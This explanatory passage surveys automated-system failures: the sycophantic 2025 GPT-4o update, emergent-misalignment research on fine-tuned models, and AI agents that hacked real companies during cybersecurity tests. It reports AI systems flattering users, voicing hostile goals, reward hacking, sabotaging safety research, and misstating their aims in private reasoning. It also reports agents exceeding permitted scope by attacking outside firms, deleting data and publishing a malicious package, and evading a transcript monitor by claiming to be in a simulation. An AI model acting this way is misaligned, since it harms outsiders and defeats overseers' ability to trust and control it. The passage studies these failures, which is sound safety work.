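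Crash statistics omit some of the harm robotaxis cause. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance for 40 minutes and a patient's injury gets worse, that harm is not counted because the robotaxi did not crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found problems of this kind alongside Waymo's claims of fewer serious injuries. Both findings can be correct, and a city has reason to want robotaxis on ordinary days and strict requirements for how they behave in emergencies.

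Regulators can also limit restrictions to the settings where the cars fail. In November 2026, Waymo stopped driving on California's freeways under an order that cited an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

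## Language models changed by small amounts of training, 2025

The way a language model treats its users comes from training, so engineers cannot look up a rule that explains it, as they can when a robotaxi pulls over after a crash. In 2025, two limited changes in training altered models' behavior far more widely than the people making the changes expected. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and encourage their impulses. Separately, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and some of the models began to praise Nazis.

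### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The resulting behaviour is known as sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides complimenting users, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A few days after the release, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company.

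OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

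The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the model's sycophancy.

OpenAI did not give the weights of its signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can do damage in combination. Suppose the training process rates each answer as

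rating = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × user approval,

where *w* is the weight of user approval. A candid answer has a primary score of 8 and an approval score of 5. A flattering answer has 6 and 9. Two teams then make separate changes, and each change raises *w* by 0.15.

| Changes made | *w* | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 7.70 | 6.30 |
| Either one | 0.25 | 7.25 | 6.75 |
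| Both | 0.40 | 6.80 | 7.20 |

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. Either change would pass a test on its own, but together they push the model towards flattery in each round of training. If this is roughly what happened, the update was a system accident, like the accident with the boiler and the extractor fan.

In an earlier, simpler account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The two accounts are compatible, since the earlier one identifies a poor measure and the later one explains how that measure gained influence. But both come from the company, which called its later findings an early assessment. An outsider would need the actual weights to check them.

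### Good results and uneasy testers

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to talk to the model, checks its safety, and then runs a trial with a small number of users. The April update generally did well in the automated tests, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

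The user trial was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery. OpenAI's trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The new reward signal also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in the trial too. The test had the same weakness as the training, much as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 ran the same program.

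None of the automated tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its written principles discouraged it. Its researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

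OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' vague sense that the model was slightly off. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had noticed something real, but their reports were too vague to show what should be measured. A test for sycophancy would have given the company firmer evidence, and its earlier discussions were enough reason to build one.

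By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that the updated model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little difference.

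### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In the second case, the researchers deliberately chose bad training data but expected its effects to stay narrow. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the team first reported in February 2025. They gave the finished GPT-4o model some additional training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer was code with a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. In replies to referees, published by *Nature* as a *Peer Review File*, the team added that it had inspected variable names and searched for words that might give the flaws away.

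On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave violent or illegal advice, and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

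The researchers used GPT-4o itself to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and separately for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted any remaining answer that scored below 30 for values as misaligned. An automated judge makes mistakes, but the researchers also read answers by hand and broadly agreed with its ratings.

Three control groups helped to narrow down the cause:

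- Some models trained on similar tasks with secure code. They did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the effect.
- Others trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Most of the effect disappeared, although the answers were the same and only the requests had changed.
- A third group trained to comply with harmful requests, a kind of fine-tuning often called jailbreaking. These models helped with harmful tasks but showed no broad hostility. The insecure-code models typically did the reverse and still refused explicit harmful requests.

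The size of the effect varied widely between models. The last four rows of the table come from a follow-up study by Chua and colleagues, as Betley's team reported it to the referees.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Insecure code | Very few |
| GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
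| GPT-4.1 | Harmful medical advice | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful legal advice | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful legal advice | 5% |

These percentages depend heavily on the questions. One referee pointed out that on another 48 questions, which the team had chosen in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 percent of the time or less. The team responded by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1. The models also gave misaligned answers more often when the team asked for answers in a code format.

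The researchers found the same pattern with training data that contained no code. They told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers, and then trained a fresh copy on the sequences, leaving out that instruction. Many sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The new model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question resembled the training examples.

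### Whether anyone had predicted it

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states in its supplement that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. There is some direct evidence for this. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the team ran "a little survey" in which it described the experiment without revealing the result, and the people it asked did not expect what happened. Few cases in this field come with a record of expectations from people who didn't already know the outcome.

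The *Nature* referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. One found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humanity very surprising. Another argued that it followed readily from earlier work. Researchers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so this referee reasoned that a narrow dataset could switch off refusal everywhere.

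That objection would explain a model losing its ability to refuse. Such a model would behave like the jailbroken control group, which complied with harmful requests but was otherwise polite. The insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests, yet gave hostile answers to harmless questions. The referee was also explaining a known result, which is much easier than predicting one. But the earlier work had shown that a small internal change can affect a model's behaviour in every subject, and someone might have asked what else could spread this way.

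### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The control group with the teaching requests suggests that the effect depends on what the code implies about its author. Someone who secretly puts a flaw in a beginner's program is probably malicious in other ways too, but someone who writes the same flaw for a security class is only being helpful. The sceptical referee thought this explanation treated the model too much like a person, and suggested that the teaching requests might simply act as a strong harmless context. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

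Evans's version starts with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who write on the internet. Later training makes it play one character, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then trains it to play a character who would write such code, and a generally malicious character is a much more familiar type than one who is kind and honest except when writing Python. This explanation doesn't require the model to judge anyone's motives.

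Some invented probabilities make the argument clearer. Suppose that before fine-tuning the helpful character is 99 times as probable as the malicious one, and the malicious one is 1,000 times as probable as the one who is malicious only about code. The helpful character writes a hidden flaw 2 percent of the time, and the other two do so 80 percent of the time. Each insecure example therefore multiplies the odds of the malicious character against the helpful one by 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40. After *n* examples the odds are

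40ⁿ ÷ 99.

Two examples make the malicious character about 16 times as probable as the helpful one. But the odds between the two bad characters remain 1,000 to one however many examples follow, because both would write the same code. Only examples from other subjects could separate them, and the dataset has none. Evans (2025) similarly suggested in *Emergent Misalignment* that the training encourages malice in one area without any pressure to stay aligned elsewhere.

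The calculation also fits the teaching requests, since a helpful character would write the flawed code when asked for it. But odds like these would make nearly every answer malicious, and GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Evans describes the result as a mixture of the old character and several bad ones, and he says that nobody has a full explanation.

He also suggests an explanation for the difference between models. To recognise the code as malicious, a model has to spot the flaw, notice that the answer doesn't mention it, and realise that it may harm the user. Weaker models may miss one of these steps. They do become misaligned after training on data that is more obviously bad.

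### A "toxic persona" inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters in the model's internal activity. They first showed that training on data other than code can also produce the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned each time, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. After training on bad car advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

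They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. The procedure had four steps:

1. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features while GPT-4o answered the test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most.
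3. They added each feature artificially to the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and confirmed that subtracting these made the misaligned models behave better.
4. They looked up the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding these features and subtracting them shift the answers in opposite directions, so the features appear to be part of the cause.

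Two later papers support this account with other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. These models gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time. The financial and sports models had also become more likely to produce misaligned answers that the medical model had written. This suggests a shared change, although the check used only ten pairs of answers.

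### How much the features can predict

Increased activity in the persona features can serve as a warning before ordinary tests detect misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, and the test found no misaligned answers at that level. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

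This is early detection more than prediction, because someone has to train the model first. It also depends on knowing which feature to watch, and Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by studying models they already knew were misaligned. When they repeated the search using only the training data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activity rose most. An investigator who read that list might have become suspicious. Wang and colleagues do not know whether the next step, showing which features cause bad behaviour, would work without tests designed for that behaviour. They also describe their case as relatively straightforward, with brief fine-tuning and a problem that was easy to provoke.

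Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to a forecast. They used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, as it processed only the test questions, to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This could help a developer who already suspects emergent misalignment find where it will be worst. It would not have helped in 2024, when nobody knew to look for emergent misalignment. Forecasting rare behaviour that no test has yet produced is a separate problem.

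### Accidental cases and incomplete repairs

Developers have since found similar effects in more ordinary training. This matters because, as the sceptical referee pointed out, no sensible company would train its main product on insecure code. Evans told 80,000 Hours about a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a model practised coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. In OpenAI's comparable experiment, cheating increased deception and interference with oversight but did not produce broad misalignment, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the training.

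Both companies also found unintended behaviour in their "helpful-only" models, which they train to answer every request and use for internal tests. Anthropic's models had somewhat malicious tendencies of their own. OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, a behaviour that Wang and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

Harmless data can also have unexpected effects. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on about 200 bird questions, with answers that used 19th-century names. The model then behaved as if it lived in that century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed old-fashioned views about women. The researchers found this effect by accident, and it doesn't occur in every model. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on 90 innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner,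 identified as Hitler and adopted his politics, though the data never named him.

A well-informed reader could at least see the connection afterwards in these cases, but not in another result, published in *Nature*. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a GPT-4.1 model, already misaligned by the insecure code, that generated sequences of numbers. Even after the researchers removed every sequence that included a number with bad associations, training another model on the rest could make it misaligned. Evans says that such transmission works best when both models descend from the same original, which suggests that the signal lies in how the models are built rather than in what the numbers mean, so inspecting the data would not reveal it.

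Emergent misalignment at first seemed easy to repair, but Evans warns that the repairs can hide the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and the misaligned answers almost vanished. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. However, models given extra training on good data, or trained with good data mixed in from the start, pass the usual tests but can still give misaligned answers when a question resembles the original bad examples.

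His team demonstrated this by training a model on recipes. Most were normal, but those with fish or seafood included a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave sensible advice on how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. The normal recipes had confined the misalignment to topics related to the sea, which few testers would think to check.

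### Whether either model had a goal of its own

Training for the GPT-4o update made agreeable answers more likely because they received higher rewards. This is enough to explain the flattery without supposing that the model had a misaligned goal, such as winning approval. Although the flattery was consistent enough to notice, there is no evidence that the model would have sought approval by other means, such as tampering with its ratings.

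Emergent misalignment looks more like a case of bad intentions, because the models' answers express them. One referee thought that some of the models seemed to want to harm people for its own sake. Betley's team avoided this conclusion and told the referees that it is "hard to claim that the misaligned model has any 'goals'". In one of the team's tests, the models behaved much the same whether the instructions offered points or took them away, which is odd for a system trying to achieve something. The same question can also get a hostile reply on one attempt and a helpful one on the next. A model that sometimes imitates a villain is enough to explain this behavior, and it could still seriously harm someone who followed its advice.

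Anthropic's cheating model is harder to explain in this way. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to maximize reward. It then planned a more acceptable reply and told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. Evans adds that current models are not very consistent and do not always reveal such plans, so even here a few passages of reasoning are not enough to show that the model pursued one aim throughout.

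## AI agents that reached real organisations during tests, 2026

The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o could do harm only through the text they gave a user, whereas an AI agent has software tools that let it act directly on other people's computers. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations during security tests.

### A closed exercise with an open connection

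Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems so that they can design suitable safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic switches off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the exercise has no connection to the outside world.

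The test environments had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built them. Anthropic thought they had no access and told the models so in its prompts. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. Four versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, broke into outside systems in seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic described all four incidents in an assessment in September.

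| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the agent did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's information | It used up its text allowance |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
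| Mythos 5 | It followed a clue that led to a public software registry | Published a harmful package that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In three of the four incidents, the agent left the exercise only after it got stuck. Mythos 5 left early and spent most of its session trying to publish the package. The registry removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

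### Months without an alarm

Anthropic found these incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sealed test through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

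The incident with Opus 4.6 happened in January but was not discovered until August. Anthropic's first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

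More review might not have caught the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic later tested a language-model monitor that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only actions and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

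Anthropic stopped its cyber tests while it added new controls. An automatic classifier now blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to check that each exercise has a solution, and to state which systems the model may attack. It asked them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim, as this one was, gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as fake.

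### The cases at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model unintended internet access (Reuters, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the hacked company's internal systems. NPR's Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague", so there is little information about how quickly Meta noticed or what it changed.

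According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The public therefore learned of the break-ins four months after they happened, though Google may have known earlier.

Anthropic says it hires outside testers partly for independent assessments and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. But three competitors used the same firm. If the same mistake left the connection open each time, this was a common-mode failure, like the loss of both guidance units on Ariane 5.

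### Accident, assigned task or unwanted aim

Anthropic revised its assessment of the incidents within six weeks. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

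The agents could get out of the test environment because it was configured with an open connection. Nolan (2026) reported that they "broke out", but they did not have to. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The January case fits this explanation best. After losing its target, the model tried to end the task eight times, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for doing so.

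An open connection doesn't explain why the agents attacked what they found. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a different test, where the testers had deliberately given it access. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". That is good advice for anyone building a test environment, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the models' judgement.

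Another explanation is that the agents had been told to attack systems as part of a capture-the-flag exercise and attacked the wrong ones by mistake. Anthropic's researchers tested this by changing one piece of information partway through a transcript and running the model again from that point. If an agent was simply mistaken, correcting the mistake should change what it does.

Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was permitted to do. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns and 67 percent of reruns with the extra evidence. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, this fell to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. An explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was still careless, because it questioned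 its permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns. In all four original runs, it attacked the same wrong company. The shared name gave it the same reason to go wrong each time, though in other cases such consistency can be a sign of a fixed wrong aim.

### The hard case of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as coming from real systems in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions.

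The researchers also strengthened the evidence that the target was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the stronger evidence, so its actions depended much less on whether it thought the target was simulated than its reasoning suggested.

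Only an unambiguous statement kept the model from publishing the package by its original route. When the researchers added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never used that route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. An agent trying to harm outsiders would have had no reason to make that change. Mythos 5 seems to have pursued the flag so strongly that it discounted any doubt it could explain away.

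The model's own recent actions also strongly influenced what it did next. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90 percent of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent if the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

None of these incidents involved a misaligned goal in the strict sense. Anthropic found no agent that pursued anything beyond its exercise, coordinated with others or tried to hide what it had done. The developers intended the models to find the flag. The problem, as in Wiener's bottle factory, was that little else counted. Anthropic's September verdict is more convincing for Mythos 5, but its July verdict still describes the January incident fairly well.

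A more troubling possibility is that training teaches some models to pursue a high score and to seek the flag only as a means to that score. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In one simulation, this version attacked an outside platform in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested, including Mythos 5, did so. The experiment shows that training can produce an agent that breaks into systems for the sake of a score, but it does not show that Mythos 5 was such an agent.

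Anthropic looked for a cause in Mythos 5's training and found no definite one, but it now regards one decision as a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on some tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable.

Another, more ordinary cause may be that many of Anthropic's training environments really are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which was true. That assumption was correct throughout training but failed under new operating conditions, much as the assumption about horizontal velocity did on Ariane 5.

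### What reruns and simulations leave open

In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the internal research model, the newest of the three it had then examined, because it stopped by itself. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it the same independent chance, the probability that it had stopped after *n* stretches would be

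1 − 0.945ⁿ.

This is about 43 percent after 100 actions and 90 percent after 400. But if a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, one run of good behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves.

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly in this case, that at least part of the situation was fake. The experiment therefore cannot show how often the models would do the same to real organisations, and nobody can responsibly test that directly.

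The researchers also looked for doubts in Mythos 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. If the result were reliable, it would suggest that the model's written reasoning misrepresented what it had registered.

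Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. METR agreed in September to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Its other recent work on Anthropic does not provide independent evidence about them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that report, and a METR study published in November examined how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The study is separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

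Outsiders know much less about the agents at Meta and Google. A break-in causes the same damage whether the agent misunderstood what it was allowed to do or disregarded the harm, so an investigator would need the transcripts and a chance to rerun the models to tell which happened.

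## What the cases share and what was known beforehand

Three of the six cases contain two separate events each, so the table has nine rows.

| Event | Assumption that failed | Did a part break its specification? | Warning beforehand | Who held it | What ended the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | A battery runs for only a few hours at a time | Unclear, since nobody has published whether the specification limited running time | Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours | Patriot Project Office | The Scud hit the barracks |
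| Patriot, 2003 | Whatever resembles a missile is one | The Tornado's transponder probably failed | Misclassified targets in tests, poor IFF in exercises | Army testers and developers | The Air Force restricted firing |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Horizontal velocity stays as low as on Ariane 4 | No | None on record | Nobody known | The rocket broke up |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A busy market can absorb more sales | None known | A general concern about cascades of automatic sales | The futures exchange | Most likely a five-second pause |
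| Cruise, 2023 | After a side impact, nobody is in the car's way | The digital map had a wrong label | None specific | Nobody known | The car took uneven wheel speeds for a malfunction |
| Waymo, 2025 | Cars ask for help at different times | No | None specific, and smaller outages had gone well | Nobody known | Waymo paused its service |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users approve of good answers | No single change was faulty, but the model departed from OpenAI's written principles | Testers thought the model slightly off, and staff had discussed sycophancy | OpenAI | OpenAI restored the previous version |
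| Insecure-code models, 2025 | Narrow training has narrow effects | No complete specification existed | None on record | Nobody known | It was an experiment |
| Anthropic's agents, 2026 | The exercise has no internet connection | The test environment was not isolated | Transcripts of a first break-in, in January | Anthropic, which had not noticed them | Mostly limits on the run, or a target that stopped responding |

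Most of these systems were working outside the conditions their designers had in mind. Alpha Battery had run for more than 100 hours, Ariane 5 flew faster than Ariane 4, and Waymo's cars were driving in a blackout that covered a third of the city. The rules that caused trouble usually made sense in their original setting, such as shutting down a broken computer when a healthy spare is available, stopping trading when prices look wrong, or moving a car out of traffic after a scrape. Faulty parts contributed to at least three of the events but would not have caused the harm alone.

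Several disasters followed a repair or precaution that covered only part of a problem. Programmers improved the Patriot's clock conversion but did not use the new version everywhere. Ariane's developers protected only four of seven variables. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. In both Patriot cases, the partial fix caused damage because of how it interacted with what was left unchanged.

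Specific warnings, where they existed, tended not to reach the people who could use them, or reached them in an unusable form. The crew at Dhahran never learned how many hours were too many. OpenAI's managers heard about a vague unease that they could not weigh against good test results.

Hand-written and learned systems differ most in what people could find out after a failure. When written software failed, investigators could usually identify the rule or number responsible, and engineers could then change it. No one can identify a line of code that made GPT-4o flatter people. OpenAI stopped the flattery by restoring the previous version, which it could do without fully explaining the cause. Repairs to learned systems are also harder to trust, as with the model that gave good advice on every subject except the sea.

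All nine events are in the table because something went wrong. Other batteries, rockets and updates have presumably relied on equally doubtful assumptions without harm, so the table can help explain how such failures happen but can't show how often they do.

### Accidents as a property of the system

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells the accident from Perrow's book. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed this. A relief valve then opened as intended but stuck, and its indicator light also failed. This took 13 seconds. The operators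 took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

Perrow argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident. He called such accidents "normal", meaning inevitable, even if rare. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for interactions between components that nobody planned or expected, and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling makes failures spread quickly. If a complex system is loosely coupled, operators who don't understand what is happening have time to find out. Engineers can foresee the failures of a tightly coupled system if it is simple.

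Perrow did not expect extra safeguards to solve the problem, because they add complexity. The publisher's summary of his *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Reorganising the staff has limits too. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains the dilemma. A tightly coupled system needs central authority because small mishaps escalate fast, but a complex one needs decisions from local people who understand how it works.

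Scharre applies the theory to the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents and adds an argument about exposure. If each encounter has a small chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in *n* independent encounters is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Defense Science Board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion of Iraq. If one observation in a million leads to a shoot-down, three million observations give a 95 percent chance of at least one. The same arithmetic applies to any repeated risk, such as falling off a ladder. Perrow's distinctive claim is that designers cannot get the probability of an accident on each occasion close enough to zero, or even estimate it, because they cannot list the interactions that contribute to it.

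Of the nine events, the Flash Crash fits this best. No firm could see how its competitors' programs would respond to its own, and at the worst point the price fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. The loss of the F/A-18 also fits, and Ding considers it the Patriot incident most compatible with Perrow's theory. The Cruise collision fits too. In that case, a raised leg and a wrong map label set the car moving again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped.

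Most of the other events lacked one of the two properties. Ariane 5 was lost within seconds, but the chain of events was short and a realistic simulation would have exposed it. Waymo's backlog was a matter of simple arithmetic. Loose coupling gives people time to intervene, but they have to know that they need to. At Dhahran the error grew slowly, and the Project Office had known about it for two weeks. The agents' runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough to stop them if anyone had been watching. Both language-model cases involved interactions that surprised the developers, but OpenAI could still withdraw its update within days, and the insecure-code models never left the laboratory.

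### Leveson's objections to Perrow

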